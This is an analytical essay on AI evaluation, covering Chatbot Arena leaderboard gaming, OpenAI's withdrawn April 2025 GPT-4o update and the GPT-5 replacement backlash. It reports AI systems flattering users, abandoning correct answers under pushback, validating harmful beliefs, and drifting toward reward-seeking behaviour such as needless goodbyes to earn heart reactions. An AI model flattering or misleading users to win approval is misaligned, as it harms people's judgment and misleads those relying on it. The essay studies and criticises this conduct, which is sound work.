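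To test how much such data might help, the researchers trained a small model three times with the same setup, drawing none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the training examples from Arena battles. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent to 42.7 and then 49.9. The last figure is 112 percent higher than the first, and that increase is the paper's most quoted number. In rating terms, the model went from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it.

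Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5 percent without Arena data to 65.9 percent with the most Arena data. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned Arena's quirks without getting better in general. They may be right, but we would also expect this result if the training had made the model better at open-ended questions, which people who ask such questions would count as an improvement.

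### Luck and taste in choosing a variant

A company that tests several variants and publishes only the best one gets a higher rating. Some of the gain is luck and soon disappears, but the rest can last indefinitely.

Suppose a company has ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,300. Each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the measurements will fall between 1,290 and 1,310, but the highest of the ten will average about 1,315. If the company publishes only that one, the model's initial rating will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 variants, the excess is about 20 points. The 17 additional variants add only about five points because extremely lucky results are rare.

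The size of the random error depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues work out that the standard error after *n* votes against equally strong opponents is about

347 / √n rating points

so an error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would look about 13 points too good. Fresh votes gradually remove this excess, since a variant's luck in private testing has no effect on how new visitors vote.

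Now suppose the variants do differ, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Luck contributes its own standard deviation of 10 points, so the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points. The best of 27 variants will then measure about 45 points above the average variant. Luck accounts for 10²/22.4², or one fifth, of that lead, so further voting will shrink it by about nine points, to 36.

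"Real" here means only that Arena's voters prefer that variant. If a company gains 36 points by making its model more cheerful, that advantage will persist after a million more votes from similar voters, even if the change does nothing for customers who want working code.

Singh and colleagues tested both situations on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

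Chance could easily produce the 17-point gap in the first result. The confidence intervals were about 20 points either side, and if they are the usual 95 percent intervals, two copies of the same model would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Four other models fit inside that gap, which shows how little a rank means when scores are this close. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is a bit over two standard errors and harder to put down to luck, so choosing between those two probably did get Cohere a version that voters liked more.

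### Which criticisms survive Arena's reply

Arena answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It rejected most of the paper's claims but promised several changes.

The biggest dispute was over how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points in a simulation. LMArena replied that its own simulation gave around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the results differed because the original simulation drew variants from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that width determined the size of the gain.

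LMArena is right that luck adds only a few points. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high on average. The paper's appendix gives 18, using an approximation that overestimates the effect. Both figures are close to LMArena's 11 and far below 100. The paper also describes its simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

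A gain of 50 points is still possible if the variants really differ. The technical note calls this harmless because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is a fair answer if the company releases the winner, but it is much less convincing if voters' taste differs from what customers need. It fails if the company releases a different model, as Meta did.

On the identical copies, LMArena said that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise, which is correct.

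It was also correct that the 112 percent gain came from Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, and not from votes on Arena. Singh and colleagues do name the test in their abstract. They chose it because its rankings correlate 98.6 percent with Arena's for models in general, but a model trained on Arena conversations could gain more on Arena-Hard than it would with human voters. The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data raises a model's Arena score, but it doesn't establish by how much.

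LMArena and the paper disagreed about open models mostly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open-source models and gave its own figure of 40.9 percent for open models. The paper's 8.9 percent covers only models with fully open licences. Adding the 29.7 percent for open-weight models such as Llama brings it to 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

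LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that developers could submit as many private variants as they liked if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were Cohere's experiments for Singh and colleagues' study, so the count is weak evidence of normal practice. The study found no private models from academic labs. An offer open to everyone still mainly helps developers who know about it and have many variants to test.

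LMArena had made its policy partly public in March 2024, when it published rules for testing unreleased models. In the same reply, though, it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which comes close to admitting that the existing rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included such a sentence.

LMArena did not deny that companies could keep poor results private. It said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which means a rejected variant's score stays hidden. It defended showing the best models more often as a way to give visitors a better experience. It also agreed to mark retired models clearly, after Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 models, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models.

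The criticism of unequal access and selective publication holds up well, but the claim that luck alone can add 100 points does not. Apart from Zuckerberg's admission about one model, we don't know how far companies have used Arena data to please voters at the expense of other users.

### The rules now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still lets every developer test multiple variants before a release, as capacity permits. Each variant appears under a codename until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000) or the developer withdraws it. Arena then sends the developer the results privately and removes the variant. It also shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models.

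Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to set a firm limit on their number, such as three at a time, but Arena has done neither.

Arena has done more about lucky scores. If a developer tests a model privately and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. In 2025, LMArena had promised this only where a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, and it required 2,000 new votes. The rule now applies to everyone, but Arena no longer says how many new votes a model needs. The number matters if votes from before the release still count, because a model with 1,000 lucky votes and 1,000 new ones would then keep about half of its undeserved lead.

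Other rules deal with the Maverick problem directly. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A developer can have a model scored shortly before its release, but must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena has tested the released version. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hold back the score.

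These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, but they would not stop Meta from releasing a model with the same tuning and earning the same votes. Developers can also choose the system prompt their model uses on Arena, and people who use the model elsewhere may get a different prompt.

### How few votes can change the leader

The top of the leaderboard can be fragile even if no company tests anything in private. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to delete to put a different model first. Because there are far too many combinations of votes to try them all, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings in full.

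In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the two deleted votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
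| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, which has 80 prepared questions and expert judges, produced a ranking that was much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest that the better questions and judges explain this. That may be right, but the researchers also found that close ratings make a ranking easier to overturn, and MT-bench compared only six models, which probably left a wider gap between first and second place.

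NBA ratings are nearly as easy to upset, although nobody doubts who won the games. The method also looks for the worst case, whereas deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The finding does not mean that the other 57,475 votes were worthless.

Two votes mattered because the models were practically tied. For a model with 4,000 votes against equally strong opponents, one completely unexpected loss lowers the rating by about 0.17 points. If two such losses decide the order, the gap is probably less than a point, and a model with a one-point lead wins only 50.1 percent of votes against the other. Users therefore learned nothing useful from seeing one of those GPT-4 versions ranked as the best model.

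Such close scores also make cheating easier. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Arena's ranking.

Larger leads are less likely to be due to chance, but Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by only seven points on the text leaderboard in November 2026. If each model had 10,000 votes, the standard error of the gap would be about five points, so the order could easily be wrong. Luck alone could also give a seven-point lead to a new model that its developer picked from ten private variants, and that lead could last until enough new votes came in.

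## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update liked in tests and criticised in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that its test users had liked, but customers complained so strongly that the company withdrew it within days. Unlike Meta's customers with Maverick three weeks earlier, OpenAI's customers had received the same version that testers liked.

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or agreed with them when they were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to tone the model down, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

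One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was more worried about answers that fuelled people's anger or urged them to act on impulse.

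### How thumbs-up data entered the training

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

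A new signal can change the model's behaviour even if nobody touches the old ones. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, the totals are

candid: 0.8 + 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

Training favours the candid answer when *w* is below 0.5 and the flattering one when it is above. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described the same kind of effect, saying that the new signals weakened the main one, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

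Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) did something similar on purpose in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to the chance of a heart reaction from the user. They then A/B tested the versions in Meta's chatbot, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score |
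|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate model that predicts the preferences of expert annotators. Answers became more cheerful, and the version with the most weight on hearts also began to say goodbye for no reason, because users often put a heart on the last message of a conversation. A company that chose between versions by hearts alone would have released that one.

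Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, so a 28 percent increase means going from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The other 99.9 percent of messages count as "no heart", whether the user was content, bored or misled.

Companies have a reason to trust these buttons. Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of thumbs-up feedback was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 5 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For hearts, the odds were 8 percent higher. But people who enjoy a chatbot will both click the button and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that training a model to earn more clicks will keep more users.

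### What OpenAI knew before the release

Results on OpenAI's own offline benchmarks, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss the fault completely. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote three system prompts for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini: one for accuracy over agreement, one for mild flattery and one for strong flattery. A fourth version had no such prompt. They gave all four versions a general knowledge test, then a second test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

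| Version | Knowledge test | Correct after pushback | Satisfaction, relative to the accuracy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| No added prompt | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mild flattery | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strong flattery | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The four versions scored almost the same on the knowledge test, but under pressure one of them abandoned nearly every correct answer. People least liked the version that abandoned the fewest.

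OpenAI's A/B test also favoured the update that users later criticised. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH therefore did better on a measure of actual use as well as on people's stated preferences.

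The A/B test probably compared HH with GG, the version from late March, which was already sycophantic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and GG was one of them. If so, the test could show only that people preferred the more flattering of two flattering models, or that they liked something else about HH. OpenAI went back to GG after withdrawing HH.

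Expert testers also chat with each candidate before a release, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries recalled a clearer warning, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and prolong the conversation, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the update's metrics were good, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

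### Experiments on flattering answers

Several teams have since run controlled tests of how people respond to flattery. The best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The model took the side of a randomly chosen half.

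Participants the model agreed with rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. But they also rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects on judgment were larger in these experiments, with willingness to make amends falling by 21 to 28 percent. Half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

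However, the model that did not flatter in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiment therefore shows that people prefer support to condemnation, but it can't show that they prefer flattery to a fair assessment.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by adding a neutral version stripped of any leftover affirmation. All five of their studies used a GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024. In one, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the flattering or the neutral version. Effect sizes are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores; 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.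 The flattering version scored higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and for making people feel valued (0.73). The two versions hardly differed on practical advice and new perspectives (0.07).

In another of the studies, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging version and chose which one to continue with. The flattering version got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

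People preferred flattery to neutrality, but mostly because of how the conversation felt. Since 45 percent still chose one of the other two options, a company that opts for flattery could annoy many of its customers.

Other experiments found that sycophancy can lower trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Yuan Sun, 2025), an experiment with 224 people, separately varied whether the model complimented the user and whether it shifted its position towards the user's. Shifting position raised trust if the tone was neutral and lowered it if the model was also complimentary. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, reports that trust fell after people worked with a model that went along with factual errors, and that they relied on it only 58 percent of the time.

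Naveed and Fain's results also suggest a limit to how much flattery helps. Neither flattering version did better than the version without an added prompt, which was already quite agreeable. However, with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a point, whereas a company with millions of users could detect a far smaller one.

These findings may differ because people notice flattery in some cases and not in others. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their versions the same instructions about tone, so the flattering one agreed with people without necessarily gushing. Sun's complimentary version flattered people more obviously. People can recognise the behaviour when asked to look for it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a difference of *d* = 2.32 between ratings of strongly and weakly sycophantic chatbots, which means that a random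 rating of the first kind would exceed a random rating of the second about 95 percent of the time. Without such a prompt, Cheng and colleagues' participants often called a model that had simply echoed them "objective" or "fair". The April update may have gone from agreement that people took for good judgment to praise that they could see was empty.

### Why the test users and the public disagreed

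The usual explanation is that users give a pleasing answer a thumbs-up right away, but the harm comes later, in a bad decision or over many conversations. Someone who is told that the cereal café has potential, for example, loses no money until they sign a lease.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 exchanges that Claude users had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. Approval was below average where users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but many users never come to regret it. Most of those who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed still held that belief.

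Users never notice some harms, so they have no particular reason to press thumbs-down. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Of those who used an ordinary GPT model, 5.9 percent found it, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw unbiased examples.

Delay can't fully explain the backlash of April 2025, however. Complaints began right away and OpenAI gave in after three days, too soon for many users to have seen the consequences of following the chatbot's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which those given an AI talked to it about personal matters in twelve sessions. Participants found the flattering version more helpful than the neutral one throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings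 with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.20), which ratings of the chatbot would not have shown.

This casts some doubt on OpenAI's first account of the episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But a longer A/B test might well have favoured the flattering version again.

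Two other differences between the test and the release probably mattered more. An A/B test reports averages, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record how strongly a user feels, so a version wins if 19 users in 20 like it slightly better and the other can't stand it. After a full release, that user can post a screenshot for others to see.

The test users also saw only their own conversations. People enjoy being called a genius less once they find out that ChatGPT says it to everyone. This would explain why the reaction came so quickly, but nobody has tested the explanation.

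### Were the critics a vocal minority?

The users who criticised the update may well have been unrepresentative. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. The A/B test, the only evidence from users selected without regard to their opinions, favoured the update. Some users' later attachment to GPT-4o also suggests that the critics weren't typical.

Not everyone who discussed the fault online was alarmed by it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports serious concern in about 9.5 percent of the discussions and a loss of trust in 1.29 percent. Some people valued the affirmation, and one self-described mental health professional defended it. Forum posts like these don't settle whether the critics were right.

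OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing more data. Neither of its accounts gives the number of people in the A/B test, how long it ran or how strongly they preferred the update. Those figures would show whether HH won by a wide or narrow margin. It would help even more to know what share of users repeatedly gave a thumbs-down, told the model to stop flattering them, or left. OpenAI says it watched "early usage and internal signals" over the weekend, but doesn't say what they were.

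The ideal test would randomly assign users to HH or GG for a month or two without telling them which they had. It would then show them how each version responds to a bad idea and ask again which they want. If most still chose HH after seeing it praise even bad ideas, the critics were a minority with different taste. If most switched to GG, their original preference depended on not knowing how HH responds to bad ideas.

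A majority preference would not make HH the better model for every purpose. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that bothered 1 percent of them would have bothered five million people. The people HH pleased most may also have been among those it served worst. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for less than a week, so it can't account for most of these cases, but versions that were available for longer had the same fault to some degree.

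The published evidence best fits the view that most users liked the update a little or didn't notice it, while a minority disliked it a lot and were right about the fault. My reading is tentative because OpenAI hasn't published the numbers that could confirm or contradict it.

### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and hallucination as reasons to block a release, as it already did with safety risks. It committed to acting on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped its release. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, would announce even small updates, and would give some future versions first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. It had not announced this update in advance because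 it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI named no sycophancy score that would block a release, so the rule still depends on someone being willing to overrule a good A/B result.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, as less validating and more ready to push back against delusions. Outside researchers have also tested later models for sycophancy. In the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, eleven models, including GPT-5, sided with the user in an average of 51 percent of disputes where a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without being prompted to flatter, matched the user's stated opinion 72 to 80 percent of the time on questions where a model unaffected by that opinion would match it 50 percent of the time. Neither team tested HH, so these results can't show how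 much OpenAI has improved since April 2025, but they do show that sycophancy persisted in later models.

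## GPT-5 and the demand to bring back GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which had better benchmark scores and a higher Arena rank. Users began asking for GPT-4o back within hours, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. People complained that GPT-5 was cold, though in April people, not necessarily the same ones, had complained that an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

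GPT-5 came out on 7 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports scores of 94.6 percent on the mathematics competition AIME 2025, 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real programming problems), and 46.2 percent on a set of hard health questions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranks the model first of the 136 Epoch tracked at the time. On Arena, GPT-5 overtook Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the overall and web development leaderboards, according to Android Central's *GPT-5 vs. Gemini 2.5 Pro*. But *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 solved 9.9 percent of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 16 percent for xAI's Grok 4.

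OpenAI ran its tests at high reasoning effort, which it called the "upper bound of what a user might experience". Most people got more variable performance because GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. Anyone who reached a usage limit got a smaller "mini" version.

The day after GPT-5 launched, Altman said that its router, which automatically switches between models, had been broken for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

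On launch day OpenAI began removing GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT, so dissatisfied users couldn't simply switch back. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model except perhaps the original.

The dispute continued after GPT-4o came back. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time the model did not return. Developers could still use some versions, but Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the version based on the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, four days later. The newest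 fixed snapshot dates from November 2024, so even developers can't use the later model that many subscribers knew.

### Five kinds of objection

Users had at least five reasons to be unhappy, and most of them would not show up in a benchmark score or a blind vote.

| Cause | Could a benchmark register it? | Could a blind vote register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and companionship | Only if it tests tone | Yes in a short exchange, but not the loss of a long relationship |
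| Usage limits | No | No |
| Routing faults | Only if run through ChatGPT itself | No, if voters compare fixed models |
| Broken working habits | Only if it reuses people's own prompts and methods | Rarely |
| Weaker answers | Yes, if it covers the task | Yes, if the voter can spot the fault |

Tone got the most attention. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes users who had named GPT-4o and thought of it as a particular person. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes."

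OpenAI had changed the tone deliberately. It described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" and said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. It also warned that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. Some of what people missed in GPT-4o was therefore probably the same sycophancy that others had complained about in April.

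But people who called GPT-5 cold may not have been describing a loss of empathy as a clinician would measure it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares several generations of GPT models on psychological safety and concludes that their empathy did not change. A model can recognise distress as well as its predecessor and still sound less friendly.

Replacing a model can also disrupt users' working habits. Lai quotes a user who had relied on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Such a user may have spent months learning which prompts worked and building a routine around the answers. Adapting to a new model can take weeks of work even if the model is better, and no launch benchmark measures that work.

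Benchmarks ought to settle complaints about weaker answers, but the evidence conflicts. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of their fiction. The user reported that GPT-5 hallucinated twice in one session and responded as if it had read a story that it evidently hadn't. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares comments in Japanese and English, includes a complaint that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Yet OpenAI found that, on typical ChatGPT prompts with web search turned on, GPT-5's answers were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

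Both could be true, since a model can get more facts right and still be worse at interpreting short stories. The router also makes early complaints hard to interpret. Someone who asked a difficult question on 7 August and got a poor answer from the fast model had good reason to call GPT-5 worse, but the reasoning model might have answered it well.

### What researchers found in the #keep4o posts

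Lai collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten codes applied, such as "companionship attribution". About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 percent expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the writer relied on the model for work or other tasks. About 6 percent expressed both. More than half of the posts received none of the ten codes.

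The 13 percent figure probably overstates how many posts were about work. It represents 192 posts, but only 55 were coded for productivity and automation, and one for relying on the model to make decisions. Lai's other codes for instrumental dependency cover feeling understood and forming a one-sided bond, so at least 136 posts must have been counted for reasons like these.

The two coders agreed 95 percent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when most codes are absent from most posts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged about 0.51.

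Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights or consent 28 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent of other posts. Language about grief and betrayal showed no clear difference. The test searched for set phrases and found only about a tenth of the posts that the human coders had marked as mentioning a loss of choice, so the exact figures are unreliable. The explanation is still plausible, because people who could have kept GPT-4o would have had much less reason to campaign against GPT-5.

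Wu's study is far larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu developed the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a small model related to GPT-4o, to sort the posts. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories. Trust or a continuing relationship appeared in 37 percent of them, the model's style and the quality of its answers in 31 percent, users' rights in 29 percent, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28 percent. Personal support and a shared working history appeared in only 11 percent.

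These categories can't fully separate the five causes because Wu groups style with answer quality and has no category for usage limits. Wu has also only partly checked the coding. On a sample of 200 posts, one human coder and a majority of five AI models agreed on the main reasons with kappas between 0.52 and 0.80, but Wu hasn't yet run the same checks on the posts' themes or demands.

By then the movement was no longer just about which model gave better answers. Among the posts that made a demand, 46 percent called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent asked for continued access to GPT-4o, and 21 percent objected to interventions such as routing and safety mechanisms.

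Both studies found people through a hashtag that means "keep GPT-4o", so they can show why supporters wanted it but not how many users agreed. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) has the same limit because it studied a Reddit community for people with AI companions, where posts about model changes jumped when GPT-5 came out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT users reacted to GPT-5 with less sadness and a weaker sense of loss than users of Replika, a companion app, did when the company removed erotic roleplay.

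### How one ranking can hide a divided public

Suppose 1,000 people each compare models X and Y ten times, and X wins 6,000 of the 10,000 votes, which gives it a lead of about 70 rating points. At least two very different populations could have produced this result.

| | Who votes for X | Total for X | If Y is no longer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | Everyone, six times in ten | 6,000 | Everyone still gets the answer they prefer more often than not |
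| Divided taste | 600 people every time, 400 people never | 6,000 | 400 people always get the answer they like less |

The Bradley–Terry model gives X the same lead in both cases because it uses only the results for each pair of models. In the second case, two in five users are worse off once Y is gone. Another million votes would only make the estimate of X's 70-point lead more precise.

Removing Y also doesn't directly help the 600 people who prefer X. They gained when X came out and could have switched to it while Y was still available. So a lead on the leaderboard is a good reason to release X, or even to make it the default, but a much weaker reason to remove Y. The company might have other reasons to remove it, such as the cost of maintaining several models. OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use.

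### Pluralistic leaderboards

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking that represents large minorities. It begins with an example in which 60 percent of users rank six models, *a* to *f*, in alphabetical order and 40 percent rank them in reverse, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is *a, b, c, d, e, f*. If users try only the top three, those in the majority will find their favourite, but those in the minority will see the three models they like least.

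The researchers' remedy is a condition called local stability. For the top *k* models on a list, it requires that

share of users who prefer an outside model to all *k* ≤ 1/*k*

for every outside model. In the example, 40 percent prefer *f* to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one third. Replacing *c* with *f* solves the problem, since everyone's favourite is then in the top three.

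The condition is weak when the list is short. For a list of two, the limit is 50 percent, so *a* and *b* pass even though 40 percent of users dislike both. For a list of one, the limit is 100 percent, so any model passes. A company that offered a single model would therefore meet the condition despite the 400 people who prefer Y.

The method builds a stable list by choosing some models, identifying the users they already serve well, and choosing the next models for everyone else. One version adds one model at a time and ranks them in the order they were added. The method needs several comparisons from the same person and has to choose them as it goes, so the researchers couldn't run it on Arena's old votes. Instead, they simulated users whose tastes were based on how 20 models ranked in each of the 20 largest groups of prompts in Arena's data.

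When simulated users stayed close to the typical taste of their group, the top four and top five of the ordinary ranking both broke the condition. With more variation only the top five did, and with a lot of variation neither did. The new rankings met the condition every time. This result matters more than the mathematical guarantee, which for a full ranking at best limits the share of users who prefer a model outside the top *k* to about 64/*k*, and so rules out nothing when *k* is 64 or less.

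The paper's appendix suggests that the neglected model was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came first in two groups that together made up 30 percent of the simulated users, but sixth in the ordinary ranking. The new methods moved it to second or third in the runs with little variation. But the released version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was already first, so the ordinary ranking had hardly excluded those users' preferences. Arena's data did break the rule, but this is poor evidence that its leaderboard failed to reflect the preferences of a large group with distinctive tastes.

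GPT-4o also placed high in the ordinary ranking. Its late March version came second in the simulation, and first in three groups of prompts with about 20 percent of the users. The underlying votes were cast before GPT-5's release, so when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, there was already public evidence from blind votes that many people liked its answers.

### Small portfolios of rankings and models

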